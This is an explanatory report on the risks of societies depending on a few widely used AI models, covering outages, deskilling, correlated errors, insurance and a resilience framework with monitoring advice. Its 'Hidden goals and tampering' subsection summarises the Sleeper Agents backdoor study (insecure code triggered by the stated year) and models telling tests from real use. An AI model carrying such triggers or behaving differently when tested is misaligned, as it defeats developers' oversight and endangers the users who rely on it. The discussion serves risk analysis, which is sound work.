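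An organization can also lose the capacity to work without AI even if every worker stays fully skilled. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. But if hospitals cut their reading staff in proportion, the remaining radiologists would have to do about 80% more work to read mammograms without AI during an outage. This is also an inference, because the trial did not examine staffing.

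If every hospital had made the same cuts, there would be no spare radiologists to hire, and training new ones takes years. The loss also weakens both protections against a shared failure, because someone who can't read a mammogram unaided can't properly check a model's reading either.

### When is it safe to give up a skill?

Societies have abandoned many skills without regret, including fast long division, which calculators now do. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that doctors may be reallocating their skills rather than losing them. A doctor who leaves AI to spot growths can pay more attention to reaching every part of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors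 need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own study as "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to the letters.

Refusing AI to protect a skill can also do more harm than losing the skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points with AI and lose 6.0 without it, average detection falls only if AI is unavailable more than 57% of the time, and no real outage comes close to that. But this argument depends on the trials' estimate of the benefit being correct, and in the Polish centres, detection with AI was lower than before AI was introduced.

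The calculator argument works best when the tool is dependable, easy to replace or not used for anything critical. Calculators are dependable and easy to replace. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* adds that arithmetic is a narrow skill, while language models could weaken reasoning, writing and judgement, which people need for almost everything, including evaluating a model's answers.

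When many people share one model, even a dependable one can fail them all on the same day, and a replacement may not have the capacity to serve them all. The safest skills to give up are those that aren't critical. Staff at a doctor's surgery lose very little if they forget how to write the newsletter, even if the model is unreliable and has no substitute, but they can't safely forget which symptoms are urgent.

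## How bad could the failure of a widely used model be?

Many people accept a model's mistakes, and some may be losing the ability to work without it, but its failure could still do no more than disrupt their work for an afternoon. A catastrophe would mean deaths on a large scale, or damage that leaves a country unable to run its basic services for months. No AI outage so far has been nearly that severe.

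### What would have to go wrong at the same time

For over-reliance on AI models to cause a catastrophe, several things would probably have to be true together:

- The models support critical tasks, such as sorting emergency calls or paying wages.
- Many organisations lose their models, or act on the same error, at the same time.
- Neither other models nor people can take over enough of the work.
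- The failure lasts longer than any stopgap.
- Services that don't use the models fail too, because they depend on services that do.

Even a short failure can do serious harm if the task is critical enough. Most ChatGPT users could get through 13 hours without it, but emergency calls can't wait that long. In September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus stopped some callers from reaching the emergency number for about 13 hours. Around 600 calls failed, and at least four people who had tried to call died.

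The five conditions for catastrophe aren't independent, which makes it more likely that all five will hold. When many organisations lose their models at once, they compete for the same replacements, which makes substitutes scarcer and the disruption longer. If each condition had an independent one in five chance of holding during a serious failure, all five would hold in only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of serious failures. Suppose instead that critical tasks and simultaneous failure keep their independent one in five chances, but each of the other three conditions has a 60% chance when those two coincide. All five would then hold in 0.2² × 0.6³, or about 0.9%, of serious failures, which is 27 times as many. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

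### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The best-documented comparison is a failure of ordinary security software. The American company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files describing new things to look for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between two parts of the Falcon program. One was built to take 21 pieces of information, but the other supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the files accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never read it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a particular value. Falcon tried to read the missing item and crashed Windows.

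CrowdStrike's checking software had missed the problem because it also assumed there would be 21 items. The company hadn't tried the file on a small group of customers first, and customers had no way to delay it. About 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing before they could download the correction. Technicians had to go from machine to machine deleting the file, sometimes after typing a 48-digit recovery key.

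Those 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations. Parametrix (2024), which monitors and insures cloud services, estimated that the failure cost the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. The table combines Parametrix's estimates with figures from Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

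| Fortune 500 sector | Share of companies disrupted | Estimated direct loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airlines | 100% | $0.86 billion |
| Health care | About 75% | $1.94 billion |
| Banking | About 75% | $1.15 billion |

The failure of CrowdStrike's Falcon software disrupted only 5% of the manufacturers in the Fortune 500, according to Cyber Daily. The average loss of $43.6 million per affected company implies that about 124 companies were affected, a quarter of the Fortune 500. Some affected companies didn't use Falcon. S&P Global reports that CrowdStrike's customers included many firms that CyberCube's risk analysts class as single points of failure for their own customers.

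*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports that 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%) had disruptions that researchers could detect from outside. Of the services whose recovery the researchers timed, 58% returned within six hours, while 8% were down for more than two days. Most US airlines were soon flying normally after the outage, but Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights over several days.

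By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online. Recovery was possible because CrowdStrike found the fault quickly and the crash had not damaged the computers. Staff could also fall back on simple substitutes, such as the boarding passes that some Indian airlines wrote by hand.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

In some ways an AI outage should be easier to repair than a fault in software installed on millions of separate machines. Most customers reach a model through the provider's computers, so the provider can fix it in one place.

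But CrowdStrike's customers could delete the faulty file, or if necessary run their computers without Falcon for a while and accept a greater risk of attack. A company that uses a model to read its insurance claims can't solve an outage by removing the model, because the claims would still need to be read.

CrowdStrike also knew which file to withdraw and had a version that worked. An AI provider can return to an older model after a bad update, but a fault that came from the training data may be in the older model too. Restoring the model also doesn't undo what people or software have already done with its answers, such as refusing a loan or sending a payment to the wrong account.

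### A long outage

The simplest route to catastrophe starts when hospitals or other essential services come to rely on a model and let their older procedures lapse. The model then becomes unavailable for weeks. Its rivals can't take on all the extra work, and a backlog grows until people come to harm.

The AI outages of September 2026 lasted only hours, so cyberattacks on hospitals give a better idea of what an outage of several weeks would be like. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals that switch to emergency procedures after an attack use them for more than 24 days on average. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes how one loss leads to another. At Dax hospital in France, staff could no longer trace which instruments they had sterilised, so they cancelled operations. Elsewhere, staff lost track of patients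 when bed monitoring failed. These hospitals lost far more than a language model, so losing only a model would probably do less harm.

The length of an outage matters because work piles up while the model is down. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 patient messages a day, and its staff can answer 600 without the model and 1,100 with it. A three-hour outage in an eight-hour day leaves about 150 unanswered messages, which the staff can clear in a day and a half once the model returns. A 24-day outage leaves 9,600, which take another 96 days to clear.

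The speculative assumption is that every adequate model would be unavailable for weeks. If any one provider failed, organisations with the computers to run downloaded models could keep using them. A war or a prolonged power failure could make most of the alternatives unavailable, but it would be a catastrophe even if nobody relied on AI.

### A shared error that nobody notices

A model can also spread errors while it keeps running. For example, an update could make it slightly worse at one task, and thousands of organisations could accept its answers without anyone connecting the individual cases.

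Suppose a model writes 10 million patient notes a day, and a faulty update makes it leave out an allergy in one note in 10,000. That is 1,000 dangerous notes a day, or 30,000 in a month. But a clinic that writes 200 notes a day would get only one such note every 50 days on average, and might not notice it, so it would have little reason to suspect the update.

*The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a lender whose credit-scoring model becomes less accurate, without any obvious sign, after the lender starts serving a new kind of customer. To detect this, the lender would have to track who is applying and how well the scores predict whether borrowers repay. The second check can be slow because borrowers can take years to default.

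Most parts of this pathway have already happened separately. Bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers for weeks in 2025, and experiments show that people often accept wrong advice. A single error that is harmful, widespread and hidden for a long time remains speculative. If thousands of healthy people suddenly died after following a model's advice, doctors would investigate. An error that slightly raised the number of deaths from heart attacks could go unnoticed for much longer, because so many people die of heart attacks anyway.

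### Hidden goals and tampering

A widely deployed model could do deliberate damage if it pursued goals its developer never intended, or if an attacker had tampered with it. The behaviour would have to escape detection during the developer's tests and while the model spread, then appear in many places before anyone could stop it.

There is good evidence that tests can miss harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

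Whether misbehaviour would lead to catastrophe is much more speculative. The model would need access to systems that can do great damage, and many copies would have to act before their operators responded. Concentration also makes tampering more attractive, because an attacker would gain more from altering a model that half the economy uses than from altering one of a hundred models in use. Using models from several developers would limit the damage, unless those models shared the same weakness.

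Concentration could also make the models safer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* points out that companies racing against many rivals may release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a dominant provider has more reason to worry about accidents because it would bear more of the consequences.

Over-reliance also makes it harder to switch off a model that behaves dangerously, because doing so causes an outage. If hospitals and payment systems can't work without the model, officials may hesitate to shut it down, particularly while the evidence is unclear. A fallback would therefore be useful even if the provider never had an accidental outage.

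### Control of access as leverage

A provider or government that controls access to a model can threaten to cut off a customer. The threat works if the customer would lose more from doing without the model than from giving in. The model might never go offline, so outage records would not show this harm.

The US order of June 2026 showed that a government can cut off a leading model worldwide within hours. But the stated reason was security, and the order isn't evidence that Washington used access to extract a concession from another country. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* quotes Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, warning that technological dependencies "can be weaponised". Two months before the order, the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, had said that a US order could shut down services Britain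 relies on.

Similar concerns apply to the computers that run the models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Risk Symposium 2026* (2026) describes research on how dependence on cloud companies can make whole states vulnerable.

The speculative step is that the threat would be strong enough to change a country's behavior on an important issue. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, which suggests how long a large customer might remain exposed. But a government that used such a threat once would give every foreign customer a reason to leave and hurt its own companies' sales.

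Countries can also build their own leverage. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on US companies had created a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that Britain aimed to develop "technologies that no one else can do without". If Britain succeeded, other countries would have the same worry about depending on it. Jagtiani prefers "managed interdependence", with a wider range of suppliers, including some from Canada, Japan and South Korea.

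### How similar models could produce similar trades

Financial regulators have analysed shared dependence more thoroughly than anyone else. In an April 2025 assessment of AI, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, identified reliance on a few suppliers of models and computing as a possible systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reached similar conclusions, as *The AI Resilience Gap* recounts.

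The committee was also concerned about models that continue to work. Banks whose models share a weakness could underestimate the same risk and make the same bad loans. Trading firms with similar models could buy the same assets and then all try to sell them in a crisis.

A simple calculation shows how selling together makes a fall worse. Suppose bad news lowers a share price by 2%. Some funds sell in response, which causes a further fall that is a fraction m of the first. That causes more selling, and so on. The total fall is:

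total fall = 2% / (1 − m)

If the funds use varied models, some will see a bargain and buy while others sell. With m at 0.2, the price falls by 2.5% in total. If nearly all the funds use similar models and sell together, m might be 0.8, and the same news would lower the price by 10%.

Xiaoxue He's study of ChatGPT outages is tentative evidence that investors who use the same chatbot make similar mistakes, but nobody has shown that language models caused a market crash. A UK survey published in November 2024 found that about three-quarters of financial firms used AI, but only about a sixth of the uses involved foundation models, and very few were fully autonomous. Those figures are now two years old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

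A model that leads banks to make bad loans may do more harm than one that sets off a sudden crash. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share indices down by 5% to 6% within minutes, but they rebounded almost as quickly. Exchanges can pause trading, and central banks can lend to firms that run short of cash. Bad loans are harder to reverse, because a bank may take years to discover that it has misjudged its borrowers. If many banks had used similar models, they would discover their mistakes at about the same time, and none would be in a position to help the others.

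Regulators have kept returning to the subject. In January 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began a long-term review of AI in retail finance that raised the issue of the sector's dependence on a few dominant providers. Recamara's *AI puts financial sector resilience under pressure, GRI forum finds* describes a forum where executives, academics and public bodies discussed risks that move fast and could become systemic. This work identifies plausible ways a crisis could happen but doesn't estimate how likely one is.

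### Why insurers worry about many claims at once

Insurance works because customers rarely all have a loss at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of making a $1 million claim in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If one shared fault causes every claim, the expected cost stays the same, as in the example of ten services on one model, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

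The CrowdStrike outage was a mild version of this kind of failure. CyberCube first estimated insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, which could be the worst single loss for cyber insurance in 20 years, according to CIO Dive. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses. Insurers coped partly because their customers bore most of the cost.

In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on how AI losses could spread. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) explains the report's distinction between concentration, where one disruption affects everyone who uses a common provider, and correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data or design. An insurer could find concentration by asking its customers which providers they use, but it might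 learn about correlation only when similar claims and lawsuits arrive from seemingly unrelated customers.

The report sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Risk zone | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Limited losses that people understand, which existing insurance can in principle cover | A shop's chatbot promises a customer the wrong price |
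| Losses with a clear cause that affect many companies at once | A provider's outage stops thousands of businesses |
| Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability | Two companies' AI agents agree a ruinous contract, and nobody can tell which was at fault |
| Systemic losses whose size and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance | Similar models misjudge the same risk across several industries |

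The report suggests that governments and insurers may have to share the cost of the largest losses, as they already do in some countries for terrorism and natural disasters. It lists rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions among the possible early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that insurers, including QBE and Beazley, were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions, so by that measure the market had not yet begun to withdraw cover.

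The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It doesn't measure how often systemic failures occur or what they cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). The Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a company that insures other insurers, also found very limited evidence on AI losses, Reinsurance News reports. According to Global Reinsurance, one failure could lead to claims under several kinds of policy, including cyber, liability and business interruption. An insurer that checks each kind separately could underestimate its total exposure.

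### Gradual disempowerment

These dangers all involve a failure, an attack or a threat, but Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI systems did what their users asked.

The argument starts from the idea that companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more of this work, competition pushes each institution to use it, since a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to respond to them, even if elections and property rights still formally exist.

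Changes in one part of society then speed up changes in others. For instance, companies that profit from AI could lobby for laws that suit them, while AI-written news and entertainment could make the changes seem normal. This can happen without any system planning a takeover, and there may never be a particular day when people recognise an emergency.

One objection is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians work hard for their votes. But pensioners live in societies that still need millions of other people's work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed. Countries that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Many depend little on their citizens' taxes and are undemocratic, though political scientists disagree about how far oil explains the lack of democracy.

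Critics can also reply that loyal AI advisers would warn people that they were losing bargaining power and help them organise against it. This objection seems serious, since the same technology could make people far better informed. But the warnings would help only if people could agree to act while they still had the power to do so. A company may know that replacing its staff is bad for society and still do it because its competitors will.

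Organisations already hand work to AI under competitive pressure, which is some evidence for the early steps of gradual disempowerment. The claims that AI will replace almost all human work, and that people will be unable to reverse the result, are predictions. Using many different models would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because competing models could replace people as thoroughly as a single model could.

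### The case for moderate harm

So far, providers have usually restored their models within hours, and customers have been able to turn to rivals. Even CrowdStrike's failure was small compared with the economy it hit. A loss of $5.4 billion equaled about two and a half hours of the Fortune 500's revenue, which was almost $19 trillion a year. Jonathan Hatzor, the chief executive of Parametrix, said in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily that his company's analysis showed the "boundaries" of a systemic loss as well as its possible extent.

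Rival providers offer less protection if the largest one fails. If Anthropic did 55% of the work, matching Menlo Ventures' estimate of its share of enterprise spending, its competitors would have to handle 2.2 times their normal load to replace it. They would probably slow down or turn some customers away. A hospital could still get service if providers put urgent work first, but providers may not know which requests are urgent.

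A short record without disasters isn't strong evidence that they are rare. ChatGPT has been available for four years. If catastrophic failures happened at random, averaging three every four years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The record alone can barely rule out a rate that high, though nobody thinks the failures are that common. People also depended on the models much less in 2023 than they do now.

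The better argument for expecting moderate harm is that companies have strong reasons to repair a broken service, and engineers usually know how. Engineers start that work immediately after an outage, because customers complain and the provider loses money every hour. But nobody starts repairing a model while its wrong answers go unnoticed.

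## How can an organisation find and reduce excessive reliance?

An organisation can find out which tasks depend on its provider's model, decide how much failure it could tolerate and prepare another way to do the work, even though it can't repair the model itself. *The AI Resilience Gap*, by Jonathan Shelby of Oxford University's computer science department, sets out a method for this. Shelby wrote it for financial firms in July 2026, but a hospital could also use most of it.

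### Shelby's AI Resilience Framework

The framework has five steps. A firm starts with the services its customers need, such as payments, and lists every AI model each one relies on. The list should include models inside purchased software and any that teams have connected without recording them. Shelby adds that the staff who check models for accuracy and fairness rarely share a register with the staff who plan for disruption, so a model can pass every check even though no one has planned for its loss.

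Next, the firm rates each model's criticality as high or low and sorts the models by substitutability. A model is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another with reasonable effort, "degradable" if staff or simpler software could keep the service going, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback. The ratings produce four tiers:

| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
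| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Inform the board, plan how to leave the provider and work on making the model replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set limits for running without the model and rehearse doing so |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Make sure the model doesn't spread into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Carry out ordinary monitoring |

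A model's tier can change even if the model stays the same. One of Shelby's examples is a customer-service assistant that belongs in Tier 2 because the firm still has a staffed contact centre. If the assistant works so well that the firm cuts the contact centre, the assistant moves towards Tier 1.

The third step is to set an impact tolerance, the longest or most severe disruption the firm will accept. Firms usually express it in hours. Shelby adds a limit on wrong answers, beyond which the firm treats the model as failed even if it still responds.

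The fourth step concerns fallbacks, which Shelby argues are useless if they are "documented but not resourced". If the people who are supposed to take over have left or forgotten how, the fallback is "fictional", and the firm should reclassify the model as irreducible.

Finally, the firm adds up its exposure to each provider. One provider might supply the customer-service assistant, some office tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. The firm could manage without any one of these for a while, but if the provider failed, it would lose them all at once.

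Shelby reports no trial of this proposal. The examples are invented, and the ratings depend on judgement, so two managers could put the same model in different tiers. Shelby also concedes that wrong answers are hard to monitor when the provider hides how the model works and can change it without notice. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) suggests that customers concentrate on testing the finished application, which they control. This proposal is also untested, but it is probably the only option for most customers.

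### What to monitor besides uptime

An uptime monitor sends a request and checks that a reply arrives on time and in the right format, so a fraud model that labelled every payment "safe" would still pass. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that alarms based on error messages won't go off when a model's behaviour drifts, and says detection can take from a day to weeks.

The software around a model can also fail silently. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug in which two requests from the same conversation overwrote each other's messages. The model then answered without part of the conversation, and the system recorded every request as a success.

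An organisation can notice such faults by monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a bank's model normally refers 20% of suspicious payments to a human analyst. If it refers only 12% of 1,000 payments in one hour, chance can't plausibly explain the drop. Either the payments have changed, perhaps because of a new scam, or the model has changed. Comparing the payments' sizes, destinations and customers with last month's would help to show which.

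The bank can also check calibration, which is how well the model's stated probabilities match what happens. If the model gives each of 1,000 payments an 80% chance of being fraud, about 800 should turn out to be fraud. This tests the answers directly, but it can be slow because customers may take weeks to notice a theft.

Fixed test cases give a faster answer. The bank keeps a set of old cases with known outcomes and reruns them on a schedule and after every change. Pinning the model version doesn't remove the need for these tests, because *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can drift while its version label stays the same.

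The product around the model can change too. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, made its work worse but did not affect the API. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal tests. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to the tool's built-in instructions.

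Fixed tests can still miss faults that affect few requests. The first bug that degraded Claude in August 2025 initially sent 0.8% of requests to one model to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A customer rerunning 500 test cases would have had about four misdirected, too few to notice. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. An organisation also needs an easy way for staff to report odd answers, and someone to compare the reports.

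If another model grades the test answers, people have to check the grader. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced the model behind a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. On the company's own test questions, its best automatic grader accepted about 90.5% of right answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. The second figure is uncertain, because they had checked only 55 of these answers by hand. A simple correction is:

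share correct = (share accepted − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375)

If the share of answers accepted falls from 85% to 80%, the share that are correct has fallen from about 90% to about 80%. The uncorrected score would therefore show only about half of the decline.

### A cheap alarm for unannounced changes

An organisation can detect that a model has changed without paying to rerun a large test every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for over four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens and looked for lasting shifts. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year per service, compared with $332 for asking 100 exam questions every hour.

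They found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 services from OpenAI. Two companies said they couldn't share details and two others didn't reply, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed.

Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's text. It uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model changes which word is more likely. Of 53 services, 8 changed persistently within 23 days. One of those changes matched a public notice that the host had replaced the model. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents a year per service.

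Neither method shows whether the answers got worse, but an organisation could sensibly use them to decide when to rerun its own test cases.

### A worked example: a bank's fraud checks

Suppose a bank's older software flags 10,000 payments as suspicious during a ten-hour day. A language model reads the details of each, releases 8,000 and refers 2,000 to analysts. Forty analysts are on duty at any time, and a payment takes six minutes to review by hand. About 200 of the payments are fraudulent, and the model normally releases eight of those by mistake. These figures are invented.

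The task is highly critical, because a wrongly released payment can cost a customer their savings and a wrongly held one can delay someone's wages. The bank still has its analysts and older scoring rules, so the model is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. If the bank had scrapped the rules and most of the analysts, the model would be in Tier 1.

Reviewing every payment by hand would take 10,000 × 6 minutes, or 1,000 staff-hours a day. The analysts have 400.

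| Arrangement | Staff-hours needed | Payments undecided at the end of the day | Frauds released without review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and analysts | 200 | 0 | 8 |
| Analysts only | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Older rules and analysts | 400 | 0 | 18 |

The last row assumes that the rules can release the 6,000 payments with the lowest risk scores, and that 0.3% of those are fraudulent. If the average fraud costs £500, the ten extra frauds cost £5,000 a day. Bringing in 60 more analysts at £30 an hour would cost £18,000 a day, so the rules are the cheaper fallback. But they leave the analysts with no spare time, so a few absences would start a backlog.

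The bank then has to decide how long it can wait before it turns to the rules. Suppose it wants no customer to wait more than four hours for a decision. In a five-hour outage, 5,000 payments arrive and the analysts clear the 2,000 that arrived in the first two hours. When the model returns, the next payment in line has been waiting for three hours. With this staffing, the longest wait is 60% of the outage, so the bank can tolerate an outage of up to 6 hours and 40 minutes.

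Most outages are much shorter than that. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* counted 22 incidents in the year to 3 September 2026, averaging about an hour each. The analysts could handle a typical outage on their own, and the bank would need the older rules only for something like the suspension of Fable 5.

For wrong answers, the bank could treat the model as having failed when 0.3% of the payments it releases are fraudulent, because at that rate the older rules do no worse. The model would then be missing 24 frauds a day instead of the usual eight. If the bank rechecked a random 200 released payments a day, it would find on average one fraud every five days normally and three every five days at the limit, so it would need weeks to be sure the model had reached the limit.

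A fixed test is much quicker. If the bank keeps 250 past frauds, the model should miss about 10 of them in normal times and 30 at the limit. An alarm set at 20 misses would detect a model at the limit about 98% of the time. The random checks are still worth doing, because old cases don't include new scams.

### Adding a second provider

A second provider's model is the most convenient fallback because it could take over within seconds. However, it may run in the same computing centre as the first provider's model, as the outages of September 2026 suggested. It may also make many of the same mistakes, so it protects against an outage better than against wrong answers.

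An organisation can avoid some faults by using the same model through another company. In August 2025, a routing bug affected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, but never more than 0.18% of those made through Amazon's cloud service or 0.0004% of those made through Google's. Switching companies wouldn't help, however, if Anthropic or a government withdrew the model.

Prompts written for one model may not work on another. Casey and colleagues had to replace their model, Claude 3 Haiku, because the provider was retiring it. Of 11 candidates, two couldn't reliably produce the format that Verint's software required, and a third needed extra examples in the prompt. Otherwise the old prompt transferred "surprisingly well", and rewriting it, whether by hand or automatically, produced no clear improvement.

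Verint's system answers questions from documents it supplies, which may be an easy case. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested prompts that researchers had shortened as much as possible for one model. Those shortened for one Google model scored an average of 96.7% on five other models, but how well prompts transferred varied sharply with the model they were shortened for.

Switching models in the middle of a conversation can lose earlier information. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 failures in which a backup model had to recall a fact from earlier in the conversation. The backup succeeded 99.2% of the time when it received the whole conversation. It never succeeded when it received only the last message, which was inevitable because the request no longer contained the fact. Pandey and Singh work for a company that sells software for this kind of switching. Many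 applications already resend the whole conversation.

A bug in an early version of the test software is more worrying. With 100 conversations running at once, the software mixed up their histories, and the success rate fell to about 28%. In a bank, the same bug could put one customer's details into another customer's case.

### Keeping a model of one's own

A downloaded open-weight model stays usable during outages and bans, and it may be good enough for the job. Verint chose the open-weight Qwen3-32B as its main replacement for Claude 3 Haiku. On the company's own test questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher (90% interval 4 to 16), and it was also cheaper and faster. But Claude 3 Haiku was an old, inexpensive model, so the result doesn't show that an open model could replace a leading one on harder work. Verint also had to use a different model wherever customers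 needed file processing.

Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company gives much less protection. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025, 34 affected open-weight models, even though anyone can download a copy of such a model that won't change. To be sure the model stays the same, the organisation has to run it itself. It then has to pay for computers that may sit idle most of the year and employ people who can install security fixes and retest the model when the task changes.

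### Older software, manual work and drills

Older software can serve as a fallback because it fails for different reasons than an AI model. Fraud rules, for example, run without a language model, and their mistakes are unlikely to match the model's closely. The rules need upkeep, because criminals adapt to them and the only employee who understands them may retire. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm has decommissioned the rules that its new model replaced, leaving a critical payment service with no fallback.

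Staff can deal with cases that no rule anticipated, but they are slow, and they may lose the skill or never learn it. The estimate of six minutes per payment might date from a time when analysts did this work all day. If each payment now takes nine minutes, the 400 staff-hours would cover only 2,667 payments instead of 4,000, and the plan would fail on its first day.

The bank can find this out in advance by running a drill in which analysts decide 1,000 real payments without seeing the model's answers, while the model keeps running as a backup. The drill would take 100 staff-hours and cost £3,000 at £30 an hour. Comparing the two sets of decisions would also show where the analysts or the model had become less accurate.

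That exercise doesn't test whether the switch works or how people cope with a growing queue. To test those, the bank has to turn the model off. In a one-hour drill, 600 payments would pile up and the longest wait would be 36 minutes, well within the four-hour limit. A drill that everyone knows about, on a quiet morning with the best analysts on duty, will make the fallback look better than it is.

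Forced upgrades also let a firm rehearse replacing a model. Casey and colleagues say the models behind Verint's products are retired roughly every 12 months. A firm that saves its test cases and the runners-up's results each time has done much of the work of choosing an emergency replacement.

### When everyone switches to the same backup

A drill at one firm takes place while the backup provider is serving its normal customers, but in a real outage every other firm may switch to that provider at the same moment.

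Suppose provider A handles 50 of every 100 requests, and provider B handles 30 but has the capacity for 40. A's requests come from ten firms, 5 from each, and all ten have chosen B as their backup. Any one firm can switch to B without trouble, so each firm's drill succeeds when run alone. If A fails and all ten firms switch, B receives 80 requests and can answer only 40. Unless B puts its existing customers first, half of their requests will fail too, although those customers never depended on A.

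Software that automatically retries failed requests makes the overload worse. In one *ContinuityBench* test, 100 conversations switched at the same time to a backup that accepted 15 requests a minute. Because each conversation retried every two seconds, the backup received up to 3,000 requests a minute and never recovered. Pandey and Singh report in *FailureAtlas* that synchronised retries after a momentary fault made 25% of requests fail permanently.

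The standard remedy is to make each program wait a random and increasing time before each retry. This prevents the pile-up but doesn't add capacity, so at 15 requests a minute, 100 requests still take almost seven minutes. Better monitoring could worsen the problem, because firms that detect the same fault and switch automatically will do so within minutes of each other.

Some evidence suggests that backups come under this kind of pressure in practice. During one ChatGPT outage, traffic to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek rose by 109% and searches for Claude nearly doubled, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* links a Claude outage to an influx of people leaving ChatGPT over OpenAI's military work. Those people had days to move, whereas a ChatGPT outage would send them all at once.

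OpenAI has also described a 40-minute outage in which a configuration error sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to too few of its computers. This shows that overload can bring down a large service, but the overload wasn't caused by users switching from a rival. Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that people leaving Claude had overloaded ChatGPT in the outages of September 2026.

Firms could reduce the danger by choosing different backups from one another, or by keeping a local model or manual process that doesn't rely on anyone else's capacity. They could also pay B to reserve capacity for them. But B would have to double its capacity to take all of A's customers, and if A were down as much as ChatGPT has been, B would need the extra computers for about 22 hours a year. B might make room more cheaply by interrupting less urgent work, such as training new models, whenever a rival fails.

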